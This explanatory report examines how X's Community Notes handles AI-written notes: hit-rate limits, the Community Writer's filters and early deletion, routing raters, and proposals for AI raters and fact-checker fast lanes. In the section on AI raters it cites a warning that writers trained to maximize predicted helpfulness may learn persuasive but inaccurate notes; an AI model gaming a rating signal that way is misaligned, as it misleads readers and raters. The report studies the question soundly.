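| June 2026 | about 6% (includes outside AI writers) | about 9% (Community Writer only) | calculated from Miller and colleagues |

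The human share held steady until at least the spring, while AI notes went from none to a substantial part of the total. This is the clearest evidence against serious dilution in the first months. The share may have fallen by June as AI output grew, but the June figure is the least certain in the table. It combines several rounded percentages, covers only four weeks, and counts notes that their writers later deleted, which the other studies may have left out. Mantzarlis excluded notes arguing that a post needed no correction. A monthly count using one definition would show whether the fall is real.

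No study has isolated the effect of AI notes on the ratings or publication of human ones. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts and excluded all AI writers except their own. R Street and De and colleagues describe what happened while AI output was growing, but cannot establish what would have happened without it. An outage at the Community Writer would let researchers test for this effect, if its cause was unrelated to how busy raters were. If human notes collected noticeably more ratings during the outage and fewer once it ended, that would be good evidence that notes compete for ratings across the platform.

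Dilution is only one possible reason for a fall in published human notes. An AI note that arrives first may collect most of the ratings under its post, or raters may prefer it. Some of the more successful human writers may also have left.

AI notes may also keep people from writing their own. Miller and colleagues call AI writing "additive", and interpret posts with only an AI note as cases where people saw the note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. But if some of those people would otherwise have written a note, the AI note replaced theirs. Indicator argued in May 2026 that AI contributors were replacing human ones. Replacement would reduce the number of published human notes without diluting ratings, because unwritten notes don't use any ratings.

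## Filtering notes before raters see them

An AI writer can save raters' time by not submitting notes that are likely to fail. Triage means choosing which posts to write about and which drafts to submit, based on a prediction of how people will rate the note. If the prediction is wrong, the writer may submit a note that fails, wasting ratings, or withhold one that X would have published, depriving readers of it. A stricter filter wastes fewer ratings but withholds more good notes.

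Ratings wasted on failed notes are fairly easy to count because X's public data includes those notes. It doesn't include notes that were withheld from raters, and nobody can be sure how raters would have judged them.

In an invented example, an AI writer drafts 1,000 notes a day. Of these, 200 are strong, each with a 30% chance of publication, 300 are middling, with a 15% chance, and 500 are weak, with a 4% chance. Every note it submits gets 20 ratings.

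| Drafts submitted | Ratings used | Notes published | Good notes withheld | Ratings per published note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20,000 | 125 | 0 | 160 |
| Strong and middling | 10,000 | 105 | 20 | 95 |
| Strong only | 4,000 | 60 | 65 | 67 |

The weak drafts use half of all the ratings and add only 20 published notes, or 500 ratings per published note. Whether that is too many depends on whether raters would otherwise have given those ratings to better notes.

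Before X allowed AI writers, Li and colleagues suggested a "prescreening layer" that would manage raters' attention by choosing among both posts and notes. X leaves most of that choice to the people who run AI writers, and encourages them to choose carefully by basing the number of notes they can submit on how well their earlier notes did.

### Daily limits as a price on raters' time

Before an account can submit notes for rating, at least 95% of its 50 most recent trial notes must have working links, at least 98% must be free of harassment and abuse, and enough must score well on X's model of note quality.

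After that, the account's daily limit depends mainly on its hit rate, which is published minus rejected notes, divided by all of its counted notes. Miller and colleagues give the formula. For hit rates between 10% and 15%, it is:

daily limit = 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 0.10)

A hit rate of 12% allows 50 + 3,000 × 0.02 = 110 notes a day. The limit rises twice as fast between 15% and 20%, and stops rising above 20%.

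| Hit rate | Notes allowed a day | Published minus rejected notes a day, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | about 1 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 12% | 110 | 13 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 or more |

(The last column assumes that X counts all the writer's notes.) A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes and get twenty times as many hits.

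Under the limit, a note that fails now reduces the number a writer can submit later. For example, a writer with 100 counted notes, of which 15 are published and 85 undecided, has a hit rate of 15%, so it can submit 200 notes a day. One more undecided note would lower the limit to 195. If raters instead rejected one of the existing undecided notes, the limit would fall to 170.

But X applies this penalty per note, so an undecided note counts the same against its writer whether ten people spent time rating it or 300 did. The formula therefore gives operators little reason to care how many ratings a failed note takes up.

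In the invented example, a writer that didn't filter its drafts would have a hit rate of 12.5%, assuming no rejections. X would let it submit 125 notes a day, of which about 16 would be published. If it submitted only its 500 strong and middling drafts, its hit rate would rise to 21%, X would let it submit them all, and 105 would be published. Submitting only the strong drafts would give it a hit rate of 30% but only 60 published notes. Under the formula, a productive writer therefore gains from filtering until its hit rate reaches 20%, and beyond that point it gains from submitting more notes.

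The formula that limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day doesn't apply to people, most of whom would do badly under it. Among human notes with at least 10 ratings or a decision, the published share exceeded the rejected share by only 1.4 percentage points in June 2026. An AI writer with the same margin could submit five notes a day, which is ordinarily the lowest limit.

### Notes that don't count against a writer

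X calculates a writer's hit rate over the last 14 days and over the writer's last 100 notes, then uses the higher rate. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings. Miller and colleagues explain that X doesn't want to penalize writers for covering posts that few people see.

Excluding notes with few ratings can greatly raise a writer's daily limit. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes in two weeks. X publishes 12 and rejects 2. Another 36 remain undecided with at least 10 ratings, and 50 remain undecided with fewer. If every note counts, the hit rate is (12 − 2)/100, or 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If the 50 notes with fewer than 10 ratings are excluded, the hit rate is (12 − 2)/50, or 20%, which allows 500.

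The rule encourages writers to try notes on obscure posts. If enough people rate the note, it may succeed, and if they don't, it usually doesn't count toward the writer's 14-day hit rate. That seems fair, since writers can't control how many people see a post, but an uncounted note can still use up to nine ratings. The rule also protects writers whose notes are so unappealing that people see them and don't bother to rate them.

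The Community Writer probably benefits a lot from the exclusion. In June, about 9% of the posts it wrote notes for got a published note. If its hit rate had been 9%, each of its accounts could have submitted 43 notes a day. It submitted more than 1,400 a day, which would have required over 30 accounts at that rate. Only 19 AI accounts were active across all operators.

Even at the maximum of 500 notes a day, the Community Writer needed at least three accounts for that volume. X limits each account separately, so an operator with several good accounts can demand much more of raters than the formula suggests. (X's developer documentation also lists a cap of 250 submission requests a day. If that cap was in force too, one account could never have reached 500 notes.)

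### Cuts after rejections and the cap on growth

Two rules override the hit rate when raters reject most of a writer's recent notes. If they rejected at least three of the writer's last five decided notes, its limit falls to five notes a day. If they rejected at least eight of the last ten, it falls to two.

These rules catch a sudden fault, such as a software update that makes a bot misread photographs, faster than a 14-day average would. They seldom affect a competent writer by chance. In the R Street Institute's data, raters rejected about 11% of the decided AI notes. At that rate, if outcomes are independent, at least three of any given five decided notes would be rejected about 1.2% of the time. For a writer whose notes fared like the human ones in Miller and colleagues' June figures, this would happen 43% of the time.

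A small writer may recover slowly from a cut, because only about a fifth of the AI notes in R Street's data had a decision. At that rate, a writer limited to five notes a day would get about one new decision a day. Undecided notes don't count towards these cuts, so a cautious note that raters neither publish nor reject is safer than a bold one. Writers can also avoid rejections by deleting notes after bad early ratings or by staying away from divisive subjects.

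The cap on growth is less strict. X won't let a writer submit more than five times its average daily number of notes over the previous 30 days. New accounts can submit 10 a day until they have written 20 notes. An account that has averaged 10 notes a day can submit at most 50 the next day, however good its hit rate. If it used its full allowance every day, it could reach 500 notes a day in about two and a half weeks.

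The cap prevents a writer from flooding raters with notes after a few good results. But it depends on how many notes the writer submitted, regardless of their outcome, so it also rewards constant activity. An operator who wants to write many notes during an election can't keep the bot idle beforehand, because after 30 days without notes its limit would be five. Submitting mediocre notes on obscure posts would keep the average up, and many of them would not count towards the 14-day hit rate.

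### Four feeds of candidate posts

X also influences triage by choosing which posts an AI writer can see. It offers four feeds, which differ mainly in how much demand for a note a post needs to be included. It also considers whether the people requesting a note have made useful requests before.

| Feed | Demand required | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a published human note that the feed included |
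|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | several requests | 428 | 10 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | several requests | 2,308 | 10 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | one request | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | one looser signal, such as a question to Grok | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73.4% |

Every writer can use the Small feed. To use any other feed, a writer must have submitted at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% rejected. The XXL feed also requires at least 100 more published notes than rejected ones in the last 90 days. These conditions limit weak writers to posts that many people have asked about, where notes have a better chance of being published.

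The XXL feed has nearly four times as many posts as the XL feed but includes only slightly more of the posts that ended up with a published human note. Its main advantage is speed. Posts generally enter it first and move into the smaller feeds as they get more requests, and a tenth of its posts arrive within nine minutes of appearing on X. But the writer has to find the few posts worth a note among 24,000 a day.

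### How the Community Writer chooses

The Community Writer begins by scoring posts with its Notable Post Model, a small neural network that estimates the chance that a post will get a published note from any writer. The model uses measures of attention (views, likes, replies and reposts), the author's followers and history with Community Notes, and the post's age, language and text. The software works through the most promising posts first, starting with the smallest feed, and takes each queue's posts from newest to oldest so that a backlog doesn't delay fresh notes.

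A note needs about 10 ratings to be published, so the model learns to drop posts that few people see as well as posts that don't need correcting. This saves ratings but makes misleading posts with small audiences less likely to get notes. The model may also learn to drop posts on subjects that past writers neglected, because a post without a published note counts as a negative example even if nobody tried to write one.

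Two language models then research each remaining post and try to draft a note. One is Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other is a version of Grok that the team trained further on what people had found helpful in past notes. Either can decline if the post doesn't need a note or good sources aren't available. Each can produce up to three drafts, and the Community Writer keeps the one that scores best on ClaimOpinion, X's model of note quality, which predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. X lets any operator use ClaimOpinion to test a draft before submission, without taking up raters' time.

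Three "rejectors" check the drafts that remain:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another specially trained version of Grok, which can do its own research and predicts whether X will publish the note.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest published notes and 100 of its latest failures, and stops it if it repeats an identifiable mistake.
- The Screenshot Rejector checks posts that contain pictures or video. If a note says an image is old, for example, the page it cites must show exactly the same image.

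A fourth, the Revision Rejector, stops the Community Writer from submitting another note on the same post unless it differs meaningfully from the one already submitted.

The Community Writer sets a lower bar for posts with more demand, accepting more failed notes so that it misses fewer good ones. On the XL and XXL feeds, it also raises the bar when the Notable Post Model was less confident about the post.

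The Screenshot Rejector reduces mistaken refusals in another way. If a draft fails the check, the software runs the check three more times and accepts the draft only if it passes all three. Suppose a well-sourced note passes any single check 80% of the time and a badly sourced one passes 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, the extra chance raises the good note's overall chance of passing from 80% to 90%, but the bad note's only from 20% to 20.6%. (Repeated checks by the same model probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.)

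### From 682,889 posts to 946 with published notes

Miller and colleagues followed posts through these steps from 2 to 29 June 2026, while the team paused updates to the software. Each percentage in the table is a share of the count at the stage above.

| Stage | XXL feed | Small feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 | 11,995 |
| Posts kept by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 (17.1%) | 11,995 (model not used) |
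| Posts with a draft | 76,787 (65.9%) | 6,938 (80.6%) |
| Posts with a submitted note | 8,981 (11.7%) | 1,969 (28.4%) |
| Posts with a published note | 946 (10.5%) | 206 (10.5%) |

(The shares with a draft leave out posts that already had a note from the Community Writer. There were 50 of these in the XXL feed and 3,382 in the Small feed.)

Only about one post in 720 from the XXL feed ended up with a published Community Writer note. But the notes the Community Writer submitted for that feed were as likely to be published as those for the Small feed, where many more people had asked for a note. The stricter filters therefore made up for the poorer selection of posts. They were still far from accurate, since about nine in ten of the posts it submitted notes for never got a published one.

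The final selection removed the most, leaving 67,806 posts with a draft but no submitted note. If each of those drafts had attracted 12 ratings, the median number of raters for AI notes in the spring, they would have received about 814,000 ratings over four weeks. That is about 29,000 a day, or roughly an eighth of the whole programme's daily average over the previous year. The saving would be smaller if raters would have given some of those ratings in addition to their usual number.

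Miller and colleagues also measured part of the loss from filtering. Before filtering, the XXL feed included 73.4% of posts with a published human note. After the Notable Post Model removed the posts it classified as unpromising, the feed included 55.8%. The model kept only 17% of the feed's posts, so it did much better than random selection, but it still removed 24% of the feed's posts that had a published human note.

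Some of these posts were only delayed, because a post that the model drops from the XXL feed may later enter a smaller feed, where the filter is weaker or absent. After filtering, the XL feed still included 64.9% of posts with a published human note, more than the XXL feed did. Miller and colleagues don't give the combined coverage of all four feeds after filtering, which would show how many posts the model excluded permanently.

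Published human notes are also an imperfect measure of what readers lose. If the model drops a post and a person later writes a successful note on it, readers still get a note, though perhaps after a delay. Readers lose more when nobody else writes one, and the coverage figures leave those posts out.

They also leave out any good notes that the rejectors withheld. If 1.4% of the 67,806 withheld drafts would have been published, the final selection kept as many publishable notes from readers as the XXL feed produced. Withholding the drafts might still be sensible, because at 12 ratings per draft, raters would have had to supply about 860 ratings for each published note. But nobody outside X can calculate the true percentage, since unsubmitted drafts never enter the public data.

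The people who built the Community Writer also wrote this evaluation. They reported the loss of coverage and released their code, which both count in the evaluation's favour. They tested the Notable Post Model's predictions against notes from other writers, so that the Community Writer's own choices wouldn't inflate the result. But they didn't test the rejectors separately or compare the system with a version that had weaker filters. Outsiders can check how often submitted notes succeed, but they must rely on the builders' account of what happened before submission.

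X could measure how often the rejectors turn down good notes by submitting a random 1% of the drafts they reject. For the XXL feed in June, that would have meant only about 24 extra notes a day. If almost none of them were published, the filters would be saving ratings while blocking few good notes. If 5% were published, the Community Writer would be withholding several good notes for every one it gets published from that feed.

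### Filters that other operators use

Li and Bakker's AI writer used a simpler filter. After gathering evidence, it dropped 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to see them as misleading and another 6.9% because the evidence was too thin. It then checked each draft's links, length and ClaimOpinion score. X published 13.1% of the AI writer's notes and rejected 1.1%, although raters still often said no note was needed.

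Those results don't show that light filtering works as well as the Community Writer's. Li and Bakker's bot worked in an earlier period, on posts that enough users had already flagged, which made the choice of posts easier. The bot averaged about 18 notes a day because the researchers had a limited budget for language models, not because of X's limits. Its results imply a hit rate of about 12%, which would allow over 100 notes a day under the formula Miller and colleagues describe, before applying the cap on growth. Research and drafting can cost a small operator enough to make triage worthwhile even without a limit from X.

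Nathan Young's early bot opened the page each note cited and checked that the text supported the note, because language models often invent links. Young found that the bot was still submitting too many poor notes, so he added three more checks: whether the post was rhetorical or sarcastic, whether the note describes something that happened rather than something that didn't, and whether it makes a significant correction.

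The question about what did happen is there because the bot saw only a small selection of search results but was quick to conclude that an event had not occurred. Young's instructions give the example of a rumour that President Trump had died. He considered a note calling the rumour false a bad one, and preferred a note that cited a Reuters report of Trump playing golf on a particular day. The filter probably stops some correct notes, since many false posts are about things that never happened and there may be no source that states this directly.

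A political fact-checking bot built by a journalist at the Poynter Institute filters by subject as well. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes how a cheap language model first discards posts that aren't about American politics. The bot then searches for fact-checks and primary sources, and a more expensive model writes a note only if the evidence directly addresses the claim. The bot also discards any draft in which the model has written a web address itself, because the model may cite only links from a real search.

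As a result, the bot is very selective. Mahadevan reports in *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* that it wrote notes for 6 of 332 test posts and refused the rest. The bot was still in X's test mode, so raters had not yet judged whether it had chosen the right six. He expects a low helpfulness rating because he chose to cover political misinformation. Under X's formula, a low hit rate would limit how many notes the bot could submit.

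Retrying rejected drafts can undermine a filter. Grok's drafts of collaborative notes must pass checks for language, spam, unusual style and estimated accuracy. De and colleagues report that the system retries failed drafts up to ten times. If a poor draft has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent poor drafts passes is 65%. The Screenshot Rejector avoids most of this problem by requiring three passes after a failure. Retrying is more useful when each new draft fixes the fault that stopped the previous one.

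Some operators have a person check notes before submission. One researcher who built a bot to answer rumours about American elections uses several language models to select posts, draft notes and check each other's work, but approves every note herself. If her review took as long as a rating, and each failed note would otherwise attract 12 ratings, she would save human time overall by stopping more than one failure in every 12 drafts. A careful review takes longer than most ratings, so she would probably have to stop a larger share. At two minutes a note, checking the Community Writer's output by hand would take about 47 hours of work a day.

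## Directing raters to notes after submission

Most notes that pass a writer's filter still fail, so it matters which ones raters spend their time on. X influences this through routing, which means deciding which raters see each note and when to stop asking for ratings. Routing can get more decisions from the same volunteers, provided X can tell which ratings are worth asking for.

### The value of one more rating

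A rating is useful to the extent that it could change what happens to a note. In this invented example, X can ask for ten more ratings on any of three types of note.

| Type of note | Chance that ten more ratings change its status |
|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 0.30 |
| Deadlocked, with many conflicting ratings | 0.02 |
| Settled, with a secure decision | 0 |

If X divides 30 ratings equally among one note of each type, it can expect 0.30 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.32 status changes. If it gives all 30 to three notes near the threshold, it can expect 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, almost three times as many.

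The number of readers matters too. Suppose the note near the threshold is on a post that 1,000 more people will see, and the deadlocked note is on one that 100,000 more will see. If every change leads to publication, ten ratings bring a note to an average of 300 people in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The deadlocked note is then the better choice, even though it is less likely to be published.

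X can't observe these chances directly, and a note's score is only a partial guide to them. A score of 0.38 after eight ratings could easily reach 0.40 with a few more, but after 400 ratings it has probably stopped changing.

The chances also depend on who gives the ratings. Note B, which only raters on the right had rated, scored 0.13. Under the same simplified assumptions, a single helpful rating from the left would lift it to about 0.77. If the left rater marked it not helpful, it would score about 0.29 and stay unpublished. (One rating has this much influence only because the example treats raters' positions as known exactly. X's additional checks would normally require several.)

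X also gives more weight to ratings from contributors who are good at identifying which notes people with different points of view will find helpful, according to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*. So the most valuable rater for a note like B is someone from the missing side with a good rating record.

### How X directs raters now

Raters find most notes by chance, but Community Notes documentation from 2024 or 2025 describes three ways X prompts them to rate. The "Needs Your Help" tab contains up to ten posts with notes that need ratings. Contributors who come across a post with proposed notes see a prompt to rate the notes, sometimes with a preview of one. X also sends alerts to randomly selected contributors, excluding the note's author and anyone who has already rated it. Contributors can choose how often they receive alerts.

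X's criteria for choosing posts, notes and authors roughly follow how useful one more rating would be. X favours recent posts that it expects to get many likes and reposts. It looks for notes that the first raters liked, especially those approaching the threshold, and avoids notes that already have so many ratings that more would be unlikely to change their status. It also favours authors whose notes have a high publication rate or a high average helpfulness score.

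The use of authors' records contradicts the R Street Institute's claim that the queue presents notes to raters "without regard for the writer's track record". Miller and colleagues also report that "top writers" get priority in rating notifications. To qualify, a writer needs a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more published notes than rejected ones. R Street's description doesn't fit the prompts to rate notes, though it may still fit many of the ratings people give on posts they happen to see.

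The documented criteria don't include the rater's viewpoint, although X designed the tab to make ratings from diverse perspectives more likely. If a note lacks ratings from the left and half the people who answer an alert are on the left, the other half's ratings will do little to help it. Alerting only people on the left would avoid that waste, but X would then be choosing who rates a note by their inferred politics. That could make volunteers suspicious of the result, even if the choice was sensible.

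Random selection also helps X detect manipulation. People who rate a note because they came across it, or because someone urged them to, may not be typical of raters as a whole. The Telegram campaigns that Columbia Journalism Review reported are an extreme case. Community Notes has announced a check for notes that would otherwise be published but score significantly lower among randomly sampled raters. X could not make that comparison if it sent all its alerts to carefully chosen people.

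Prompts can also change which subjects get attention. Community Notes is less likely to show notes in the tab if they contain words such as "spam", "scam" or "dropship", because contributors complained that these notes sometimes overwhelmed it. This may make the tab more pleasant to use, but it makes it harder for fraud warnings to get ratings. Many human-written notes warn about fraud. In R Street's data, a service that detects cryptocurrency scams was among the sources human writers cited most.

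Gong and Wu (2026) found a similar side effect among writers in *The Effects of Request Alerts on the Diversity and Visibility*, which examined 54,874 English notes by 318 top writers. Some notes were written while X displayed an alert that users had requested one, and others were written without an alert. The alerts shifted writers towards political topics, which already dominated. Raters may respond differently, but X's preference for posts it expects to become popular could narrow their attention too. Meta similarly orders its rating feed by how recent and how viral each post is.

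### Deleting notes after a few ratings

Besides finding notes that deserve more ratings, routing involves giving up on notes that don't. The Community Writer does this with its Deletion Model, which withdraws notes that early ratings suggest X will not publish. Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Every 60 seconds, the software retrieves the latest ratings of the Community Writer's notes.
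2. It sorts the raters into three groups according to whether their estimated viewpoint is positive, neutral or negative, and counts the helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings in each group. It also counts the tags that raters attached.
3. A logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model, uses these counts to predict the note's eventual status.
4. With three or four ratings, the software deletes the note only if the model is highly confident that it will fail. From five ratings onwards, a lower level of confidence is enough.

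The team trained the model on snapshots of older notes, taken at up to ten points during each note's first 30 ratings. A model trained only on complete sets of ratings would be poorly prepared to judge a note with just three ratings.

Contributors no longer see a note after it is deleted, so it can't use up any more of their time. The note still counts towards the writer's daily submissions and stays in the total used to calculate the writer's hit rate. An operator therefore can't submit notes carelessly and erase the failures, but benefits from deleting a note before raters reject it, because a rejection would lower the hit rate further.

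Early deletion is probably one reason the Community Writer uses relatively few ratings. In June 2026, its average note got about 40% as many ratings as the average note by anyone else, though some of the difference must come from its choice of posts.

The first few raters may be unrepresentative, so the model may delete a note that later raters would have approved. To see how much this matters, suppose a writer follows a cruder rule and deletes any note whose first three ratings are all "not helpful". It submits 1,000 notes, of which 100 are good enough to be published if raters judge them fully. Each rater has a 70% chance of marking a poor note "not helpful", and every note the writer doesn't delete gets 12 ratings.

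| Chance that an early rater turns down a good note | Good notes deleted | Poor notes deleted | Ratings saved | Ratings saved per good note deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 3 | about 309 | about 2,800 | about 1,000 |
| 60% | about 22 | about 309 | about 3,000 | about 140 |

In the earlier example of an unfiltered AI writer, it took 160 ratings to get one note published. At that rate, saving 1,000 ratings is worth about six published notes, which far outweighs losing one good note. Saving 140 ratings is worth slightly less than the note lost. Even the better result depends on raters using the time they save to rate other notes.

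Early raters may well be harsher than later ones, because the first people to see a post are often its author's followers, who may resent a correction. The Deletion Model counts ratings separately for each viewpoint group, so it can learn to give less weight to disapproval from one side than to disapproval from both. But three ratings spread over three groups are very little evidence, and people on the same side can differ in their loyalty to the author.

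The low minimum also makes it easier for hostile groups to get a note deleted. The Community Writer may withdraw a note after three ratings, while X needs five to reject one. Once a note is deleted, later raters can't change the outcome, as they could if it were still undecided.

If a note is still unpublished one hour or three hours after submission, the Community Writer reconsiders the post and may submit a replacement, which starts over with no ratings. In June, it drafted revisions for 35,993 of these posts but submitted them on only 1,363, and X published notes on 78 of those.

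Mistaken deletions can also affect later notes. The Recent Context Rejector uses notes deleted because of their ratings as examples of failure, so a few unrepresentative raters could cause the Community Writer to withhold similar drafts.

Miller and colleagues show that the model's predictions improve as ratings accumulate, but they don't say how many of the deleted notes X would otherwise have published. Outsiders could estimate this by running the released code on the early ratings of human notes, which the model doesn't delete, and counting the notes it would have deleted that X later published. The result might differ for AI notes, but it would show whether three ratings are usually enough.

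X could also make early stopping less final. If a note's early ratings are poor, X could stop prompting contributors to rate it but leave it visible to those who come across the post. This would save fewer ratings than deleting the note, but would give later raters a chance to disagree. X could apply the same rule to every writer. At present, an AI writer can see live ratings only if it has as many net published notes as the XXL feed requires, so the writers whose notes fail most often are the least able to withdraw them early.

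### Priority for writers with good records

R Street proposes a queue that sends raters first to notes by writers who have done well before. A writer's record is available before a note has any ratings, when X has little other information for judging it. Two of the AI accounts in R Street's data did much worse than the others, and it makes sense to give their notes less attention.

Much depends on how X measures a writer's record. R Street would rank writers by verdict success rate, which ignores undecided notes. A writer with 9 notes published, 1 rejected and 90 undecided would therefore rank above one with 30 published, 20 rejected and 50 undecided. The published share of all adequately rated notes would be a better guide to whether a writer's next note is worth raters' time.

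Any such measure also depends on what people write about. In R Street's data, X published 5.7% of human notes on politics and 11.2% of human notes on celebrities and entertainment. Writers who correct political claims will therefore tend to have worse records than equally careful writers who correct celebrity gossip, and a queue based on those records would direct raters away from political notes. Comparing writers only with others who cover similar subjects would reduce this effect.

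Newcomers have a more serious problem, because they get fewer ratings without priority and need ratings to build the record that would earn it. In R Street's data, X published 8.9% of human notes and rejected 4.1%. At those average rates, a person would need to write about 210 notes to have ten more published than rejected. Miller and colleagues report that only 3.5% of the people who wrote notes in June 2026 met the criteria for top writers.

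A short record is also unreliable. If X has published 2 of a new writer's first 10 notes, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. With 20 published out of 100, it narrows to about 13% to 29%. X would therefore need to reserve some prompts for notes by new writers, chosen partly at random, even though many of those notes would fail. This uses ratings now but lets X discover good writers it would otherwise overlook.

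Established writers need testing too. An operator can replace the language model behind an account overnight, and Miller and colleagues point out that AI writers may change over time or combine several ways of writing in one account. An account's record under the old model may therefore poorly predict the quality of notes from the new one. It helps to give more weight to recent notes and to rely less on the record once a note has ratings of its own.

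Priority could also increase the influence of writers that are already successful, including X's own Community Writer. If X gave Community Writer priority, its notes would collect more ratings, which would help it keep its lead over outsiders. That lead might be deserved, but outsiders would find it hard to tell how much came from better notes and how much from better access to raters.

### AI ratings as a first sort

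Routing leaves the total amount of human judgment the same. R Street suggests supplementing it with AI raters trained on past human ratings, with different models representing different political perspectives. Their initial assessments would help bring promising notes to people's attention. R Street also suggests labeling AI ratings publicly, giving them less weight than human ratings, and reviewing them regularly for bias.

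Software could assess every note within minutes, including notes that no person has seen. People would still make every decision if AI ratings only changed the order in which they saw notes, but counting those ratings towards a note's status would break the rule that only people decide. Giving AI ratings less weight wouldn't necessarily keep the decision with people. If each counted for a tenth of a human rating, 100 of them would equal ten human ratings, and software can produce 100 ratings at almost no cost. X would need to limit their combined influence on each note.

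The main objection is that AI raters would learn from the same human ratings that AI writers already use to improve their notes. Li and colleagues propose training AI writers by predicting how different types of user would rate a draft and combining the predictions into an expected helpfulness score. They warn that writers trained to maximize helpfulness may learn to produce persuasive but inaccurate notes. An AI rater based on similar predictions could overrate the same notes and move them to the front of the queue.

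Existing tests don't settle how well simulated ratings would sort notes on X. Li and colleagues cite *Supernotes* (2025) as an example of predicting how different kinds of users would rate notes. That system combines several proposed notes into one, and Miller and colleagues report that its developers evaluated it offline with recruited participants. The evaluation tested whether people like the combined notes, not whether the predictions would direct raters well on a live platform.

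The Community Writer's Helpfulness Rejector samples its prediction five times for each draft, and other filters remove more drafts. Even so, only about one in ten posts with a submitted note got a published one in live use. Such predictions are better than random selection for choosing which notes to show raters first, but they are far too unreliable to replace raters' decisions.

### AI help for human raters

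Software could instead help people reach their own judgments. Li and colleagues suggest checking tools meant to keep raters from relying on how convincing a note sounds. In one version, an AI looks for misquoted sources, contrary evidence and faulty logic while another defends the note. The rater reads the exchange and decides which is right.

This could make ratings more careful, and perhaps faster. R Street assumes that a rating takes 1.5 minutes, including reading the post and checking the sources. If an aid halved that, ten ratings would take 7.5 minutes instead of 15. But many raters may spend only a few seconds on each rating. Reading a debate would slow them down, and some might skip the note.

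Li and colleagues acknowledge that an aid could make the same mistakes as an AI writer. A shared aid would also make raters less independent. If twenty people read the same mistaken critique and mark a note not helpful, the bridging algorithm counts twenty judgments that all depend on one error. Agreement between left and right would then be weaker evidence of a note's quality, because both sides could be repeating the aid's critique. X could test for this by showing the aid to a random half of a note's raters and comparing their ratings with the other half's. The paper proposes these tools as research and doesn't report a trial.

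### Reusing approved notes

When the same false claim appears in many posts, raters needn't judge a new note each time. X already shows a note about an image or video on other posts that reuse it. In 2023, X reported that tens of thousands of notes had appeared this way within minutes. Other notes in the first days of the Israel–Hamas war appeared a median of about five hours after the post. Community Notes has since announced that the most successful AI writers can write notes on images and video, which sometimes appear on thousands of posts. If 20 ratings are enough to publish a note that then appears on 1,000 posts, raters have given one rating for every 50 posts.

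Mistakes spread just as widely. A note saying that a photograph is from an earlier war would be useful under a post presenting it as new, but unnecessary under a news report explaining that the photograph is old. Software that only recognizes the image can't tell these posts apart.

Written claims are harder still to match, because a slight change of wording can alter the meaning. Li and colleagues argue that whether two posts are similar enough depends on how raters see them in context, and warn that attaching notes where people don't think they belong could damage trust. They ask whether X should label adapted notes, let people object to the match separately from the note, and require human review before software changes a note's wording. Collecting a few ratings of the match would take much less effort than rating a new note, and would still catch some errors.

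Software that recognizes similar text could also help when several writers submit nearly identical notes on one post. Li and colleagues propose grouping these notes and showing raters a small, varied selection. This would keep raters from splitting their ratings among notes that make the same point, but the software might choose the weaker version or group notes that differ in an important detail.

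### A fast lane for professional fact-checkers

Some fact-checkers want certain notes to bypass the rating process. Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, sets out proposals from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which certifies fact-checking organizations. Platforms would give certified fact-checkers a "fast lane", either approving their notes automatically or prioritizing them for immediate display. Certified fact-checkers could also verify volunteers' notes so that urgent ones could skip the vote.

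The argument is partly about speed and partly about whether facts should depend on agreement. Mündges objects that requiring agreement between opponents lets partisans block accurate notes. A deadlocked note may be correct, but directing more raters to it won't get it published if one side keeps rejecting it. Mündges also reports that notes on X that link to fact-checking articles are twice as likely to win agreement, which suggests that many raters value fact-checkers' work.

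To show how much more professionals can achieve, Mündges compares the 900 notes that became visible in the first six months of Meta's American programme with the roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union that carried fact-checking labels over a similar period. The comparison is misleading because it sets notes against posts. A platform can attach one fact-check to many matching posts, so much of the difference may come from reuse.

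The main objection is that automatic approval would remove the test the programme depends on, which is approval from both sides. Li and colleagues point out that large parts of the public distrust professional fact-checkers. Publishing a note without that approval might correct a post sooner but persuade fewer of the people who most need the correction. The network also has a stake in the outcome, since it certifies fact-checkers and wants platforms to pay them.

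To save time in a different way, X's Community Notes announced an experiment, limited to some users in the United States, that previews notes while they are still collecting ratings if early ratings from people with different perspectives are strongly positive. This keeps the requirement for agreement but accepts weaker evidence of it. A fast lane for certified fact-checkers could also keep the requirement, by alerting a varied group of raters as soon as a fact-checker submits a note. The fact-checker would get an answer sooner, and raters could still reject the note.

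## Whether raters tire or leave

Routing can only redistribute the ratings that people are willing to give. If volunteers cut back or quit because there is too much to rate, X loses rating capacity just as AI writers propose more notes. In October 2025, Indicator wrote that the Community Notes community "may be showing signs of fatigue", but it based that on figures about people who write notes. None of the available studies directly measures fatigue among raters.

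### Telling fatigue from other losses

Rater fatigue is a decline in how much or how carefully people rate, caused by the rating they have already been asked to do. To detect it, a researcher would have to follow the same people and compare their rating after heavy and light periods. Heavy periods often coincide with big news, which also changes what there is to rate, so the best comparison is between people whose loads differ by chance. X has the data for this because it sends rating alerts to randomly selected contributors. Among people who chose the same alert frequency, some will have received more alerts by chance. If those people later rate a smaller share of the notes they see, or overlook more broken links and misquoted sources, the extra alerts have probably tired them.

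Departure means a person stops rating altogether. The date of their last rating shows this once enough time has passed to rule out a break. But people also leave because they quit X or lost interest in the news, so departure is weak evidence of fatigue.

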